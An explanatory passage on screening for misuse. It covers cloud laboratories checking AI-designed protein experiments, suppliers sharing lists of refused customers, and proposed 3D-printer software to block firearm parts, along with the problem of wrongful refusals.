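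Cloud laboratories are better placed than machine shops to check for misuse because they see the whole procedure as well as the materials. In the protein experiment with GPT-5, software checked that the robots could carry out each design before they ran it. A laboratory could add a safety check at the same point and hold unusual runs until staff had spoken to the customer.

Each supplier sees only its own orders, so a customer refused by one can try another. Suppliers could make this harder by sharing warnings about customers they have refused, but this would also spread mistakes. A student wrongly refused by one supplier might then be unable to buy from any other, so a shared list would need a quick way to appeal.

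When people make a part on their own machines, no supplier can ask questions about it. In early 2026, politicians in New York, Washington State and California proposed requiring new 3D printers to include software that detects firearm parts and prevents them from being printed. A similar mechanism could in principle cover other controlled parts.

The software would have to judge a part mostly by its shape. A tube with a few holes might belong to a gun, a bicycle pump or a school project, and nearly everything people print is harmless. If the software wrongly refused only one harmless print in 1,000, a million printers making 100 parts each per year would produce 100,000 wrongful refusals a year. Printers sold before such a law took effect wouldn't have the software, and a rule written only for printers wouldn't cover milling machines, which can cut many of the same shapes from metal.
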